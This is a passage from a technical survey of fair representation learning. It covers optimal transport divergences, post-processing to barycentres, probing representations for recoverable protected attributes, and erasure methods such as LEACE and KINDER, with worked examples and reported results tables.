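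Blurring has a side effect. Even between two identical groups, a blurred plan moves people around, so the cost is above zero. The Sinkhorn divergence corrects for this by subtracting what each group costs when compared with itself:

$$S_\varepsilon(P,Q)=\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon(P,Q)-\tfrac12\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon(P,P)-\tfrac12\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon(Q,Q).$$

Choosing ε is like choosing the kernel width in MMD. In the earlier MMD example, Z was −1 or +1 for men and −2 or +2 for women. With ε = 0, the divergence is the squared W₂ distance, which is 1. It falls to 0.77 at ε = 10 and 0.09 at ε = 100. For very large ε, only the difference in means remains, which is zero here. The three women and three men differ only by a shift, so their divergence is 0.04 at every ε.

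In *Exploiting MMD and Sinkhorn Divergences for Fair and Transferable Representation Learning*, Oneto, Donini and colleagues (2020) train a one-layer encoder shared by many related tasks, with a separate linear classifier on top for each task. For each task, the loss includes the prediction error and a distance between men's and women's representations, and these are summed over all tasks. They compare three distances: the difference in means, MMD and the Sinkhorn divergence.

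Their datasets contain exam results from 139 London schools, grades in ten exams for 5,000 University of Genoa students, and film ratings from the Movielens website. The table gives results for an encoder that has a nonlinear activation and does not receive A. It shows the error in percent, then the demographic parity gap between the sexes in percentage points.

| Method | Schools | University | Movielens |
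|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 6.8 / 6.8 | 8.9 / 15.1 | 7.7 / 9.1 |
| Edwards and Storkey | 9.9 / 1.0 | 12.4 / 10.1 | 9.9 / 0.3 |
| LAFTR | 10.1 / 1.6 | 11.1 / 9.9 | 9.4 / 0.2 |
| Equal means | 7.9 / 0.9 | 10.4 / 9.1 | 8.7 / 0.1 |
| MMD | 7.5 / 0.7 | 10.2 / 7.2 | 8.3 / 0.2 |
| Sinkhorn divergence | 7.1 / 0.6 | 10.0 / 7.4 | 8.9 / 0.4 |

All three distances did better than the adversaries on the schools and university data. MMD and the Sinkhorn divergence performed about equally well, and matching the group means did almost as well, probably because the classifiers are linear.

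Oneto and colleagues also left out one task, trained the encoder on the others, and fitted a new linear classifier to the fixed representation. With the Sinkhorn divergence, the gap on the new task was 1.7 points for the schools and 0.8 for Movielens. On the university data, the gap was still 11.5 points, compared with 17.5 without a constraint. The method of Edwards and Storkey had a lower error and a smaller gap there.

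They prove that a small average MMD on the training tasks carries over to new tasks drawn from the same source, up to a term of order $\sqrt{r/T}$, where r is the number of coordinates of Z and T is the number of tasks. This guarantee is weak with only ten exams. They don't prove a corresponding result for the Sinkhorn divergence.

### Measuring dependence in text classifiers

Instead of comparing two groups, one can compare the real pairs of Z and A with pairs in which A comes from a random other person. If Z and A are independent, shuffling changes nothing. The Wasserstein dependency measure is the distance between the two distributions of pairs:

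$$I_W(Z,A)=W_1\bigl(p(z,a),\,p(z)\,p(a)\bigr).$$

Mutual information compares the same two distributions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations* (Leteno, Perrot and colleagues, 2025) shows that the optimal transport measure is a weighted sum of demographic parity gaps when it is applied to a prediction Ŷ instead of Z. For example, if two equally large groups have positive prediction rates of 30 and 10 percent, and distances are sums of absolute differences, the optimal transport measure equals 0.2.

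Leteno and colleagues use the measure to train text classifiers. They first train a separate network to predict A from the text, and freeze it. They then train the classifier to reduce both its prediction error and the dependence between its last hidden layer and that of the frozen network. A critic estimates this dependence from real and shuffled pairs of hidden layers. They limit the critic's slope by clipping its weights to ±0.01. Newer ways of limiting the slope gave worse results.

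Because the network is frozen, the method needs the protected attributes of only a small number of people. On Bios, a dataset of short biographies used to predict which of 28 occupations a person has, the network predicted sex with 99 percent accuracy after training on 1 percent of the data. Training it instead on 8,640 artificial sentences from another dataset worked almost as well, and the final classifier was about as fair.

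Moji is a set of tweets. The task is to predict whether a tweet's sentiment is positive, and the protected attribute is whether the tweet is in Standard American or African American English. The gap in the table is the root mean square, over the outcome classes, of the difference in true positive rates between the groups. The probe is a network with one hidden layer, and β is the weight on the dependence term.

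| Method | Moji: accuracy | Moji: gap | Moji: probe for A | Bios: accuracy | Bios: gap | Bios: probe for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.3% | 38.8 | 87.9% | 82.3% | 14.9 | 98.0% |
| Dependence term, β = 1 | 75.2% | 8.6 | 86.9% | 82.4% | 11.0 | 96.5% |
| Dependence term, β = 100 | 67.9% | 5.3 | 83.0% | 81.2% | 12.1 | 77.7% |

The accuracies give each class equal weight. With β = 1, predictions became much fairer on Moji and somewhat fairer on Bios, without any loss of accuracy. An adversarial method that used the same fixed text encoder had gaps of 18.5 and 12.7 points. But with β = 1, the probe could still identify the protected attribute almost as easily as before. Raising β to 100 made the attribute harder to identify, especially on Bios, though predictions on Bios became slightly less fair than with β = 1. The method is a good way to train one fair classifier,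 but an owner could not safely release the hidden layer as a representation.

### What a small distance guarantees

How can the distance between groups be small while a probe still recognizes them? The guarantee that the Wasserstein distance gives depends on how steep the later classifier is. If the slope of a score function Ψ is at most K, then

$$\bigl|\mathbb E[\Psi(Z)\mid A=1]-\mathbb E[\Psi(Z)\mid A=0]\bigr|\le K\,W_1 .$$

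This follows because Ψ/K has a slope of at most 1, so it is a possible critic, and no critic can give a difference larger than W₁. Feng and colleagues take the idea of a bounded slope from Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, who also require it for fairness between individuals because it means that similar people receive similar scores. Zhao shows that if a regression model treats similar people similarly, the distance between the two groups limits how much its errors can differ between them. Zhao therefore proposes a Wasserstein penalty on the representation.

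The slope of a yes/no decision is unbounded, because the answer jumps at the cut-off. Suppose every woman has a score of 0.49 and every man 0.51. The distance between the groups is only 0.02, but a cut-off at 0.5 gives a yes to all of the men and none of the women. A probe would also identify everyone's sex perfectly. Limits on mutual information don't have this weakness, because they apply to every classifier, however steep.

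Jiang and colleagues prove that, for scores between 0 and 1, the Wasserstein distance between two groups' scores equals the demographic parity gap averaged over all possible cut-offs. This explains the example, where the gap is 100 points for cut-offs between 0.49 and 0.51, which make up 2 percent of the range, and zero everywhere else, so the average is 2 points. With the three women and three men, the gap is 33 points for any cut-off between 0.2 and 0.8, and the average is 20 points. A small distance therefore rules out a large gap at most cut-offs, but the gap can still be large at the cut-off a lender uses.

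The Wasserstein distance also depends on the scale of Z. An encoder can divide all of Z by ten, which makes the distance ten times smaller but removes no information, since a later user can multiply by ten. A decoder with unrestricted weights can also undo the scaling during training, so the reconstruction error doesn't prevent it. An owner who reports a Wasserstein distance should compare it to a reference, such as the typical distance between two members of the same group.

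Adding noise gives a guarantee for every classifier. Suppose the owner adds normal noise with standard deviation σ to each coordinate of Z and releases a single draw per person. Moving someone's Z by a distance d then changes the probability of any decision by at most 0.4d/σ. Averaging this over the cheapest transport plan gives

$$\text{demographic parity gap}\ \le\ 0.4\,\frac{W_1}{\sigma},$$

where W₁ is the distance before adding the noise. With σ = 0.1, the groups at 0.49 and 0.51 allow a gap of at most 8 points instead of 100. Shrinking Z no longer helps the encoder cheat, because the noise drowns out the useful information along with everything else. The price is a loss of accuracy for every purpose that depends on fine differences in Z.

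Leteno and colleagues face the same difficulty when they derive a limit on the dependence between predictions from the dependence between hidden layers. Their limit contains an extra term for the share of people whose predicted class scores only slightly higher than the next one. If many people are close to a boundary, the limit is weak even when the distance between hidden layers is small.

### Moving scores to a common distribution

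A transport plan can also specify how to change the data. According to Jiang and colleagues, Feldman and colleagues (2015) changed the inputs to remove bias before training, and Gordaliza, del Barrio and colleagues (2019) did so by transporting the features of each group.

Finished scores are easier to move because they are single numbers. A post-processing method finds each person's rank within their group and replaces their score with the barycentre's score at that rank. In the example, the women's scores rise from 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and the men's fall to the same values. Both groups then have the same distribution, so demographic parity holds at every cut-off. The order within each group stays the same.

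Jiang and colleagues prove that moving scores to the W₁ barycentre changes as few decisions as possible, averaged over all cut-offs. Each score in the example moves by 0.1, which changes an average of 10 percent of decisions when the cut-off is chosen at random. But other targets do equally well, since leaving the men's scores unchanged and raising every woman's score by 0.2 also changes 10 percent of decisions on average.

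When two groups differ in size, the W₁ barycentre is the larger group's distribution, so only the smaller group's scores are adjusted. If two thirds of the people are men, raising only the women's scores changes 6.7 percent of decisions on average, while moving both groups to their weighted average changes 8.9 percent. The weighted average does better under the squared distance and spreads the adjustment over everyone. The number of changed decisions is not enough to choose between the two methods, because the choice also depends on what the scores are for.

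The same paper describes a second method, which adds the distance to the barycentre to the training loss of a logistic regression. One version takes A as an input, and another uses A only to compute the penalty during training. The table below shows the results on Adult, with four groups defined by race and sex. The gap at 0.5 is the sum of each group's difference from the overall positive rate, and the last column is the sum of the average gaps between pairs of groups over all cut-offs.

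| Method | Error at a cut-off of 0.5 | Gap at 0.5 | Average gaps between pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic regression | 14.2% | 0.413 | 0.806 |
| Constraint on positive rates at one cut-off | 20.5% | 0.065 | 0.166 |
| Wasserstein penalty, with A as an input | 19.9% | 0.014 | 0.044 |
| Wasserstein penalty, without A | 23.0% | 0.010 | 0.023 |
| Moving the scores to the barycentre | 17.4% | 0.013 | 0.042 |

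The version without A is hardly better than a model that marks nobody as a high earner, which has an error of about 24 percent. On data from 1,994 US communities, where the task was to predict which ones have crime rates in the top 30 percent, both versions of the penalty had an error of 31.3 percent and a gap of exactly zero at a cut-off of 0.5. These results suggest that the models may have given every community the same answer. Jiang and colleagues chose the settings with the smallest average gaps, and milder settings would presumably have kept more accuracy.

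Moving the scores gave the best combination of error and gap on Adult. It worked less well on the communities data, with an error of 32.1 percent and a gap of 0.226. That data had eight groups and only 1,495 training examples, so the estimates of each group's distribution were probably poor.

### The smallest loss under exact parity

When a model predicts a number, such as a salary, transport gives the best possible fair prediction. Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, ask how much the mean squared error must rise if predictions have to follow the same distribution in every group. Let f* be the most accurate prediction from X and A, $P_a$ its distribution in group a, and $w_a$ that group's share of the population. They prove that

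$$\min_{g\ \text{fair}}\ \mathbb E\bigl[(f^*-g)^2\bigr]=\min_{\nu}\ \sum_a w_a\,W_2^2(P_a,\nu).$$

The left-hand side is the extra squared error of the best fair prediction g, beyond the noise that no model can predict. The right-hand side is the cost of moving every group to the barycentre. The argument has two steps. If g is fair, it has the same distribution ν in each group. Within group a, replacing f* by g moves the predictions from $P_a$ to ν, and no way of doing so can have an average squared change below $W_2^2(P_a,\nu)$. Conversely, moving people by rank achieves this minimum in every group at once, so the best fair prediction comes from choosing the cheapest ν. (The proof assumes that each group's predictions have a continuous distribution. Otherwise, people with tied scores might have to be separated at random.)

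In the running example, everyone moves by 0.1, so exact parity raises the mean squared error by 0.01. For any two groups, the increase is $w_0w_1W_2^2(P_0,P_1)$, which here is ¼ × 0.04 = 0.01.

Chzhen and colleagues explain the formula for the fair prediction with the example of an employer who wants to set salaries without reproducing the market's pay gap between two groups. A minority worker whose market salary is at the 70th percentile of their group receives the same fair salary as the majority worker at the 70th percentile of theirs. That salary is the average of their two market salaries, weighted by the size of the groups. If the minority is a quarter of the population, and the market salaries are $40,000 for the minority worker and $60,000 for the majority worker, both receive $55,000.

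The employer pays each minority member at this percentile $15,000 more and each majority member $5,000 less. This adds $10,000 for one pair, but the majority has three times as many people, so the total wage bill stays the same.

The method works with any trained model. The owner estimates the distribution of the model's predictions in each group, using a sample of people whose group is known, even if their outcomes are not. Chzhen and colleagues add a tiny amount of random noise to break ties, and prove a guarantee that holds for any model and any data. If the smaller of two groups has N people in the sample, the expected value of the largest parity gap over all cut-offs is at most $6/\sqrt{N+1}$. With 10,000 people in the smaller group, this bound is about 6 percentage points. The guarantee covers only fairness and does not ensure that the predictions are accurate.

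They tested the method on five datasets. For Portuguese school students' grades, with sex as the protected attribute, applying it to a random forest reduced the largest gap over all cut-offs from 45 to 2 points and raised the mean squared error from 3.59 to 4.18. For law students' grades, with race as the protected attribute, the gap fell from 11 to 2 points and the error rose from 0.046 to 0.064. On average, the method's gap was 53 percent smaller and its error 12 percent larger than those of an earlier method by Agarwal and colleagues.

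The result for classification is similar, except that the target distribution is over definite answers instead of scores. In *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing*, Xian, Yin and Zhao (2022) prove that the lowest possible error under demographic parity is again the minimum value of a transport problem. Suppose someone has a probability of 0.6 of being a high earner. Moving them to "yes" adds 0.4 to the expected error, and moving them to "no" adds 0.6, because these are the chances of being wrong. The best fair classifier minimizes the total expected error while giving each answer to the same share of every group.

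Suppose the six scores in the example are true probabilities. An unconstrained classifier marks one woman and two men as high earners, and its expected error is 33.3 percent. Parity requires marking equal numbers of women and men, and marking either one or two of each raises the error to 36.7 percent. Marking half of each group gives the same error, but the classifier would have to decide at random whether to mark the middle person in each group. The method of Xian and colleagues may require such random decisions in general, and it works for any number of groups and classes. If the scores are not the true probabilities, the resulting classifier still satisfies parity, and the additional error is limited by how far the scores are from the true probabilities.

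Demographic parity ignores the possibility that groups differ in ways that ought to count. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* applies the same map separately at each level of an underlying ability. It finds the rank of a student's predicted grade among those of equally able students of the same sex, then averages the predicted grades at that rank across the sexes. Because ability is continuous, the method divides it into intervals. Narrower intervals make the comparison more exact but leave fewer students in each one. The method also assumes that ability can be inferred from a student's record and sex, and that ability is independent of sex. The fairness of the result depends on how well both assumptions hold.

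### When each method needs the protected attribute

In the running example, the map changes a score of 0.4 to 0.5 for a woman and 0.3 for a man, so applying it requires knowing the person's sex. All the methods that move scores have this requirement, while those that add a penalty need A only during training.

| Method | What it changes | Needs A to make a prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Representation | No |
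| Oneto and colleagues | Representation | Optional |
| Leteno and colleagues | Classifier's hidden layer | No |
| Jiang and colleagues, penalty | Weights of a logistic regression | Optional |
| Jiang and colleagues, moving scores | Finished scores | Yes |
| Chzhen and colleagues | Finished scores | Yes |
| Xian and colleagues | Final decisions | Yes |
| *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* | Finished scores | Yes |

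Moving the scores does not change the model's internal representation, so it offers no protection if the owner releases that representation. The owner could instead release only the moved score, which is in effect a perfectly fair one-coordinate Z. But a predicted income is of little use for predicting illness. A user who knows a person's sex and the two groups' original distributions can also reverse the map, recovering a woman's original score of 0.4 from her moved score of 0.5.

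## How much of the attribute can still be recovered

Researchers often judge a fair representation by the quantity it was trained to reduce, such as an adversary's accuracy, an MMD or a Wasserstein distance. The previous sections gave examples in which each of these was low and everyone's sex could still be recovered from Z. A probe is a more direct test and works for every method.

### How probing works

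The data owner freezes the encoder, computes Z for people whose sex they know, and trains a new classifier on some of them to predict sex from Z. If the classifier does better than chance on the rest, Z still contains usable information about sex. If it doesn't, a different classifier might still find some.

The chance level depends on the measure. On Adult, always guessing "man" is right about 67 percent of the time, so a probe with 70 percent accuracy is barely better than chance. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of correct guesses among men and among women, is easier to interpret because chance is always 50 percent. The earlier formula, 2b − 1, also converts it into a demographic parity gap, so with a balanced accuracy of 60 percent, a hostile user could produce a gap of 20 points.

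An owner who wants class-conditional invariance should supply both the adversary and the probe with data in which men and women have the same mix of incomes.

The training adversary is a poor substitute for a probe because the encoder changes whenever the adversary learns a pattern, so the adversary's weights are always somewhat out of date. A probe trains on a fixed Z for as many steps as it needs. The encoder has also learned to hide sex from one specific network, whereas the probe can be larger or of a different kind, such as a set of decision trees.

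### New probes against adversarial training

In an early demonstration, *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a recurrent network to predict either a tweet's sentiment, as indicated by its emojis, or whether it mentioned another user. The protected attributes were the tweeter's race, sex and age. The race labels came from an earlier project that inferred them from location and wording, so they largely reflect dialect. Each attribute was equally common in both classes of each task, so chance was 50 percent and knowing the attribute alone did not help with the task.

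The network learned the attributes anyway. Elazar and Goldberg then added an adversary with a gradient reversal layer. The adversary's accuracy fell to around 50 percent and stayed there. On the sentiment task, it was 49.0 percent after 50 passes through the data. A new probe with the adversary's architecture, trained and tested on the same tweets, reached 56.0 percent. The table shows the accuracy of new probes in all four experiments.

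| Task and attribute | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions, sex | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The adversary removed some of the information, but much less than its own accuracy suggested. A probe accuracy of 63.1 percent allows a parity gap of up to 26 points. On 166,000 tweets that the encoder had never processed, which are closer to what a real user would have, the probe for race on the sentiment task reached 59.7 percent accuracy.

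Elazar and Goldberg tried to strengthen the adversary by giving it up to 8,000 hidden units instead of 300, increasing its weight, and using up to ten adversaries at once. Five adversaries reduced the probe's accuracy on the sentiment task to 54.8 percent, but with ten, the network could not learn its main task. No setting worked best in every case, and none removed an attribute completely. When they made race correlate with sentiment in the training data, larger adversaries removed less of the information about race. The probe's accuracy was 60.6 percent with the standard adversary and 69.4 percent with one of 5,000 hidden units.

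A probe recovered race with 62.2 percent accuracy even from the tweets the encoder was trained on, so overfitting alone does not explain why race can still be recovered. Rare words seem to be part of the explanation. Tweets that at least nine of ten probes classified correctly contained rarer words than tweets on which the probes were evenly split. Such words may appear too seldom in training for the encoder to learn to remove the information about race that they carry.

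The same thing happens with tabular data. *Fair Normalizing Flows* (Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev, 2021) tested LAFTR and two other adversarial methods on Adult, comparing probes of the same kind as the training adversary with probes of other kinds. For LAFTR, the training adversary had one hidden layer of 8 units and the new probe had three layers of 200. For the other two methods, simple preprocessing of Z before training the probe was enough.

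| Method | Accuracy for income | Accuracy for sex, training adversary's kind | Accuracy for sex, other probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Forgetting | 86.0% | 66.7% | 74.5% |
| MaxEnt-ARL | 85.9% | 50.0% | 85.2% |
| LAFTR | 86.1% | 72.1% | 84.6% |

MaxEnt-ARL looked perfect by its own standard and was the worst of the three by the other.

An artificial example in the same paper shows that adversarial training can fail to remove the attribute even when fairness and accuracy don't conflict. The records have two coordinates. One group's records lie around (−3, 3) and (3, 3), and the other's around (−3, −3) and (3, −3). The outcome is positive if both coordinates have the same sign. Flipping both signs for the second group makes the groups identical and keeps the outcome predictable, so the attribute can be removed without losing accuracy. Balunović and colleagues ran adversarial training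 100 times from different starting points, and it rarely removed the attribute.

### Eight methods and an automated search for probes

Most papers on fair representations test them with a few hand-picked probes, which makes their results hard to compare. Cerrato and colleagues applied the same demanding test to eight methods on six datasets: Adult, COMPAS, German credit, a bank's marketing records, and census data from Alaska and Hawaii. For each method and dataset, they split the data at random 15 times. On each split they compared 100 network settings by threefold cross-validation, kept the best, and retrained it with 11 values of the fairness weight γ, from 0 to 1. The experiment required about 225,000 model fits.

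Automated machine learning software built the probes by trying many combinations of classifier, preprocessing and settings and keeping the best one. It searched from scratch for each representation, which took another 110,000 fits. The results split the methods into two halves.

| Method | Type of representation | Best probe when γ is high |
|---|---|---|
| Variational fair autoencoder | Noisy | About chance |
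| Variational method of Moyer and colleagues | Noisy | About chance |
| Binary units that switch on at random | Noisy and coarsely quantized | About chance |
| The same units without randomness | Coarsely quantized | About chance |
| Adversary with gradient reversal | Deterministic | Often well above chance |
| MMD penalty on an ordinary network | Deterministic | Often well above chance |
| Normalizing flow shared by both groups | Deterministic | Often well above chance |
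| Prototypes | Deterministic in the software used | Often well above chance |

A quantized representation allows each number only a few values. The two MMD-based methods gave different results, so the type of representation seems to matter more than the penalty. The prototype result may depend on the software, which returned the same continuous numbers each time it encoded the same person. Drawing a single prototype at random, as the first section suggested, would have made Z noisy and coarse.

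The methods' decisions gave no hint of this difference. On most datasets, all eight offered about the same combinations of accuracy and fairness. On COMPAS the adversarial method did best, yet the probes still recovered race from its representation. Cerrato and colleagues explain that when A and Y are correlated, a weak final classifier has small gaps simply because it is weak. (A network can also infer the attribute in order to satisfy parity, which a later section describes.)

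Reaching chance is a weak result by itself, because at γ = 1 the training loss ignores the outcome and an encoder that gives everyone the same Z is optimal. Moyer and colleagues could predict sex with 88.2 percent accuracy from the variational fair autoencoder, probably because the version they tested still retained enough information to predict income well. More surprisingly, deterministic encoders often failed to reach chance even when fairness had most of the weight.

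### Can a one-to-one network lose information?

Cerrato and colleagues explain the pattern with a theorem. Suppose every layer of a network is one-to-one, so that two different inputs never produce the same output. Then, for every layer,

$$I(Z;A)=I(X;A).$$

Entropy depends on the probabilities of the values, not their names. A one-to-one layer renames the records without merging any of them, so H(Z) = H(X). The same is true within each group, so H(Z|A) = H(X|A). Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the theorem.

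A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant, and applies a one-to-one function, such as tanh or the sigmoid, to each number. Cerrato and colleagues conclude that deterministic networks of this kind cannot remove sensitive information, even if Z is shorter than X.

That conclusion is too strong, because the matrix need not be one-to-one. Suppose a record consists of two yes/no features, a perfect proxy P for sex and an unrelated feature B, and the encoder computes

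$$Z=B+wP.$$

With w = 0, Z is independent of sex, so a deterministic layer can remove the attribute completely. A matrix that shortens a list of numbers must map some different lists to the same output, but the records in a finite dataset rarely include such a pair. In the example, Z has four different values, and so identifies everyone's sex, unless w is exactly 0, 1 or −1. The theorem is best read as a statement about typical weights.

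The example also shows why the mutual information is hard to minimize directly. It is one bit for almost every w and drops only at isolated points, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't guide training. Cerrato and colleagues note that this happens whenever the inputs are discrete. An adversary's loss has a usable gradient that can push w towards zero, but gradient steps rarely reach exactly zero.

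If training stops at w = 0.001, Z can be 0, 0.001, 1 or 1.001. In principle, Z still contains all the information about sex, and a decision tree can extract it with three splits. No linear rule can, and a small neural network would need enormous weights to do so. Cerrato and colleagues acknowledge that constant mutual information does not imply constant probe accuracy. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much of the information that the theorem shows is in Z a given classifier can extract.

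If normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is added to Z, the best possible guess of P is right 50.2 percent of the time, while the best guess of B is still almost always right. Rounding Z to one decimal place removes P completely and leaves B intact. Noise and rounding can thus remove most or all of the trace of A that training leaves, provided that this trace is small compared with the noise or the rounding step. With w = 0.5, neither would help much.

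The theorem also doesn't apply to ReLU, a common function that replaces negative numbers with zero, because ReLU maps many inputs to the same output. This exception matters less in practice. When Cerrato and colleagues used ReLU in the adversarial method, the probes did about equally well at every γ. Training did not remove the attribute even though removal was possible in principle, so the theorem cannot be the whole explanation. Weak adversaries are probably also part of the reason.

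Computers also store numbers with finite precision. In the usual 32-bit format, the sigmoid of anything above about 17 rounds to exactly 1, so those inputs can no longer be distinguished. Elsewhere the format keeps about seven significant digits, more than enough to preserve a difference of 0.001. An owner who wants rounding to remove information must deliberately round much more coarsely.

### A separate flow for each group

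Even the best automated search cannot rule out a better probe. Balunović and colleagues avoid the search by building encoders for which they can calculate the best possible adversary.

"Fair Normalizing Flows" uses a separate one-to-one encoder for each group. Two women never have the same representation Z, but a woman and a man can, and in that case Z does not reveal which of them it came from. The theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes a single encoder for everyone. Each encoder is a normalizing flow, a network of invertible steps that lets one compute exactly how much it stretches or compresses each region. If the owner knows how probable every record is among women and among men, they can use the flows to compute the exact density of Z in each group.

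The best adversary needs no training. For any z, it guesses the group in which z is more probable. If Δ is its score, on the scale from 0 to 1 used for LAFTR, then no classifier on Z can have a parity gap above Δ, and no probe can have a balanced accuracy above

$$\frac{1+\Delta}{2}.$$

Because Δ itself is hard to optimize, training reduces a smooth upper bound on it, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergences between the two densities.

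Encoding categorical data requires no training. Suppose there are three kinds of record, which make up 50, 30 and 20 percent of the women and 20, 50 and 30 percent of the men. Without encoding, Δ is 0.30. The owner can rank the kinds by frequency within each group and give the men's most common kind the same Z as the women's most common kind, and so on. The distributions of Z then agree exactly, so Δ is zero. Balunović and colleagues prove that no other one-to-one encoding gives a smaller Δ. But this may give low-earning women the same Z as high-earning men, so a second version matches records separately within each predicted outcome. The owner can mix the two versions at random.

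The guarantee holds against every classifier, but only for the densities that the owner supplies, which are usually estimates. If each group's estimated distribution is off by less than ε/2 in total variation (the largest error in the probability of any event), the true Δ can be up to ε higher than the calculated one, and usually nobody can compute ε. Sampling error is a much smaller problem. With correct densities and about 3,500 people per group, the true Δ exceeds the measured one by at most 0.05, with 95 percent confidence.

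The estimates were good enough in the experiments. On Adult, the calculated limit on a probe's accuracy was 61.1 percent and an actual probe reached 59.6 percent, while accuracy for income was 84.4 percent. On the Health data, a classifier's parity gap fell from 39 to 8 points and its accuracy fell by 3.9 points. On the communities and crime data, reducing Δ from 1.00 to 0.23 lowered accuracy from 85 to 69 percent. Parikh and colleagues, who found that most well-known methods fail to remove demographic information, used these flows in their own tests on tabular data. On Adult, the score of their independent probes fell from 0.93 to 0.58.

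The owner needs to know each person's sex, including that of new people, to choose the right encoder. Because the encoders are invertible, anyone who obtains them and knows a person's sex can use Z to reconstruct that person's entire record. Balunović and colleagues also warn that the effects of poor density estimates are largely unexplored, particularly for high-dimensional data such as images.

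### Certificates from a finite number of cells

*FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) avoids density estimates by allowing Z only a small number of values. Its encoder is a decision tree that sorts people into cells by attributes such as whether they are over 24 or have a degree, and gives everyone in a cell the same Z. Training favors splits that separate high from low earners and leave the groups evenly mixed. The tree uses A only during training.

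With a finite number of cells, one can find the best adversary by counting. If $p_0(i)$ and $p_1(i)$ are the shares of women and men in cell i, its balanced accuracy is

$$b=\tfrac12\sum_i \max\bigl(p_0(i),p_1(i)\bigr).$$

Suppose three cells contain 50, 30 and 20 percent of the women and 30, 30 and 40 percent of the men. Then b = ½(0.5 + 0.3 + 0.4) = 0.6, so no classifier on Z can have a parity gap above 20 percentage points.

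The owner knows these shares only from a sample, so the method computes confidence limits for the overall size of each group and for the mix within each cell. It widens the cell limits because they must all hold at once. It then adds a margin for the number of people in each cell. This produces a certificate, an upper limit on the parity gap that holds with 95 percent confidence. Each step uses data that had no influence on the quantity it checks.

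The certificate applies to the owner's finite sample, assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, and covers every classifier a user might train. Jovanović and colleagues argue that no earlier method met all these conditions and also produced limits below 100 points on real data. The certificate does assume that the sample and the later users' data come from the same population, and that users add no other information to Z.

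On the Health data, a classifier trained on one representation had 79.3 percent accuracy and a parity gap of 26.2 points. The certified upper limit on the gap was 39.1 points. Jovanović and colleagues trained 24 more classifiers of various kinds on the same representation, half of them to be as unfair as possible, and all had gaps below the limit. Several classifiers trained only for accuracy had larger gaps than the original one, so measuring the gap with a single classifier can underestimate it even when nobody is trying to be unfair.

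Coarse cells lose some useful information. The most accurate trees were up to 1.5 percentage points less accurate than a classifier trained on the original data. Under strict fairness settings, one tree for US census data had only six cells, a parity gap of 0.5 points and an accuracy of 75.1 percent. The certificates become tighter with more data, and the tree takes seconds to train. Its accuracy and fairness were comparable to or better than those of neural methods on these tabular datasets, but a small decision tree is unlikely to represent images well.

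### Erasure that stops linear models

Owners of large pretrained models may want to remove an attribute from existing representations without retraining. *LEACE* (2023), by Nora Belrose and colleagues, provides a formula for this that makes the covariance between Z and A zero. When there are two groups, this means both have the same average Z. An earlier method, RLACE, pursued linear erasure through an adversarial game, as *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) explains.

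If μ is the mean of Z and Σ its covariance matrix, the new representation is

$$z'=z-\Sigma^{1/2}P\,\Sigma^{+1/2}(z-\mu).$$

Read from right to left, the formula centres z, rescales it so that all directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance, picks out the direction in which the groups' averages differ (the matrix P), undoes the rescaling, and subtracts the result from z. Among all edits of this form that equalize the averages, it changes Z the least. The owner needs A to compute the matrices but not to apply them to new people. If A is available for everyone, a second formula makes an even smaller change. For example, if two groups of equal size have averages of 1 and 3, it adds 1 to every value in the first group and subtracts 1 from every value in the second.

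After the edit, no linear model can predict A with a lower log-loss or squared error than a model that ignores Z. This holds exactly on the data used to compute the formula, and approximately on new data from the same population. The edit does not protect against nonlinear models. In the earlier MMD example, where Z was ±1 for men and ±2 for women, both groups already have the same average, so LEACE changes nothing. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that for a yes/no attribute the formula removes at most one direction.

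The same paper points out that linear scores can also remain informative when judged by how they rank people. Suppose Z is 0 for every woman, and for men it is 1 with probability ¾ and −3 with probability ¼. Z averages zero for both sexes, so logistic regression learns nothing about sex from it. But a randomly chosen man ranks above a woman 75 percent of the time, and a cut-off at 0.5 selects 75 percent of the men and none of the women. LEACE therefore suits an owner who wants to stop ordinary linear training from picking up the attribute, but not one who expects hostile users.

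*KINDER* (Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to nonlinear differences. It first turns Z into a long list of cosines of random combinations of its coordinates, as Louizos and colleagues did to approximate MMD. It then computes each group's average of this list and projects out the directions in which the averages differ. Because the cosines are nonlinear functions of Z, this step can remove differences that LEACE misses. Further rounds can also match covariances and higher moments. Like LEACE, the method needs A only to find the directions.

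Mogharabin and colleagues prove that, with exact averages, the groups agree on every statistic that the owner chose to match, and they describe this as a guarantee that does not depend on any particular classifier. In the simplest version, the guarantee covers only the averages of the new features, so the groups can still differ in other ways, as they can after LEACE matches the averages of Z. The groups' distributions are fully equal only under extra assumptions, such as that the chosen statistics determine the whole distribution. Another theorem, about projecting Z directly, assumes that each group's Z is a linear transformation, plus a constant, of a hidden quantity unrelated to A. With one yes/no attribute, the simplest version removes a single direction from a long list of cosines, and a strong nonlinear probe could presumably reconstruct much of the original Z from the rest.

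The main experiments measure the fairness of predictions instead of running strong probes. The table shows results for a language model on the biographies and tweets from the section on optimal transport. The gap is again the root mean square difference in true positive rates.

| Method | Bios: accuracy | Bios: gap | Moji: accuracy | Moji: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 80.9% | 16.2 | 80.1% | 17.5 |
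| LEACE | 80.7% | 14.5 | 79.9% | 18.6 |
| KINDER | 81.9% | 15.2 | 79.2% | 14.1 |

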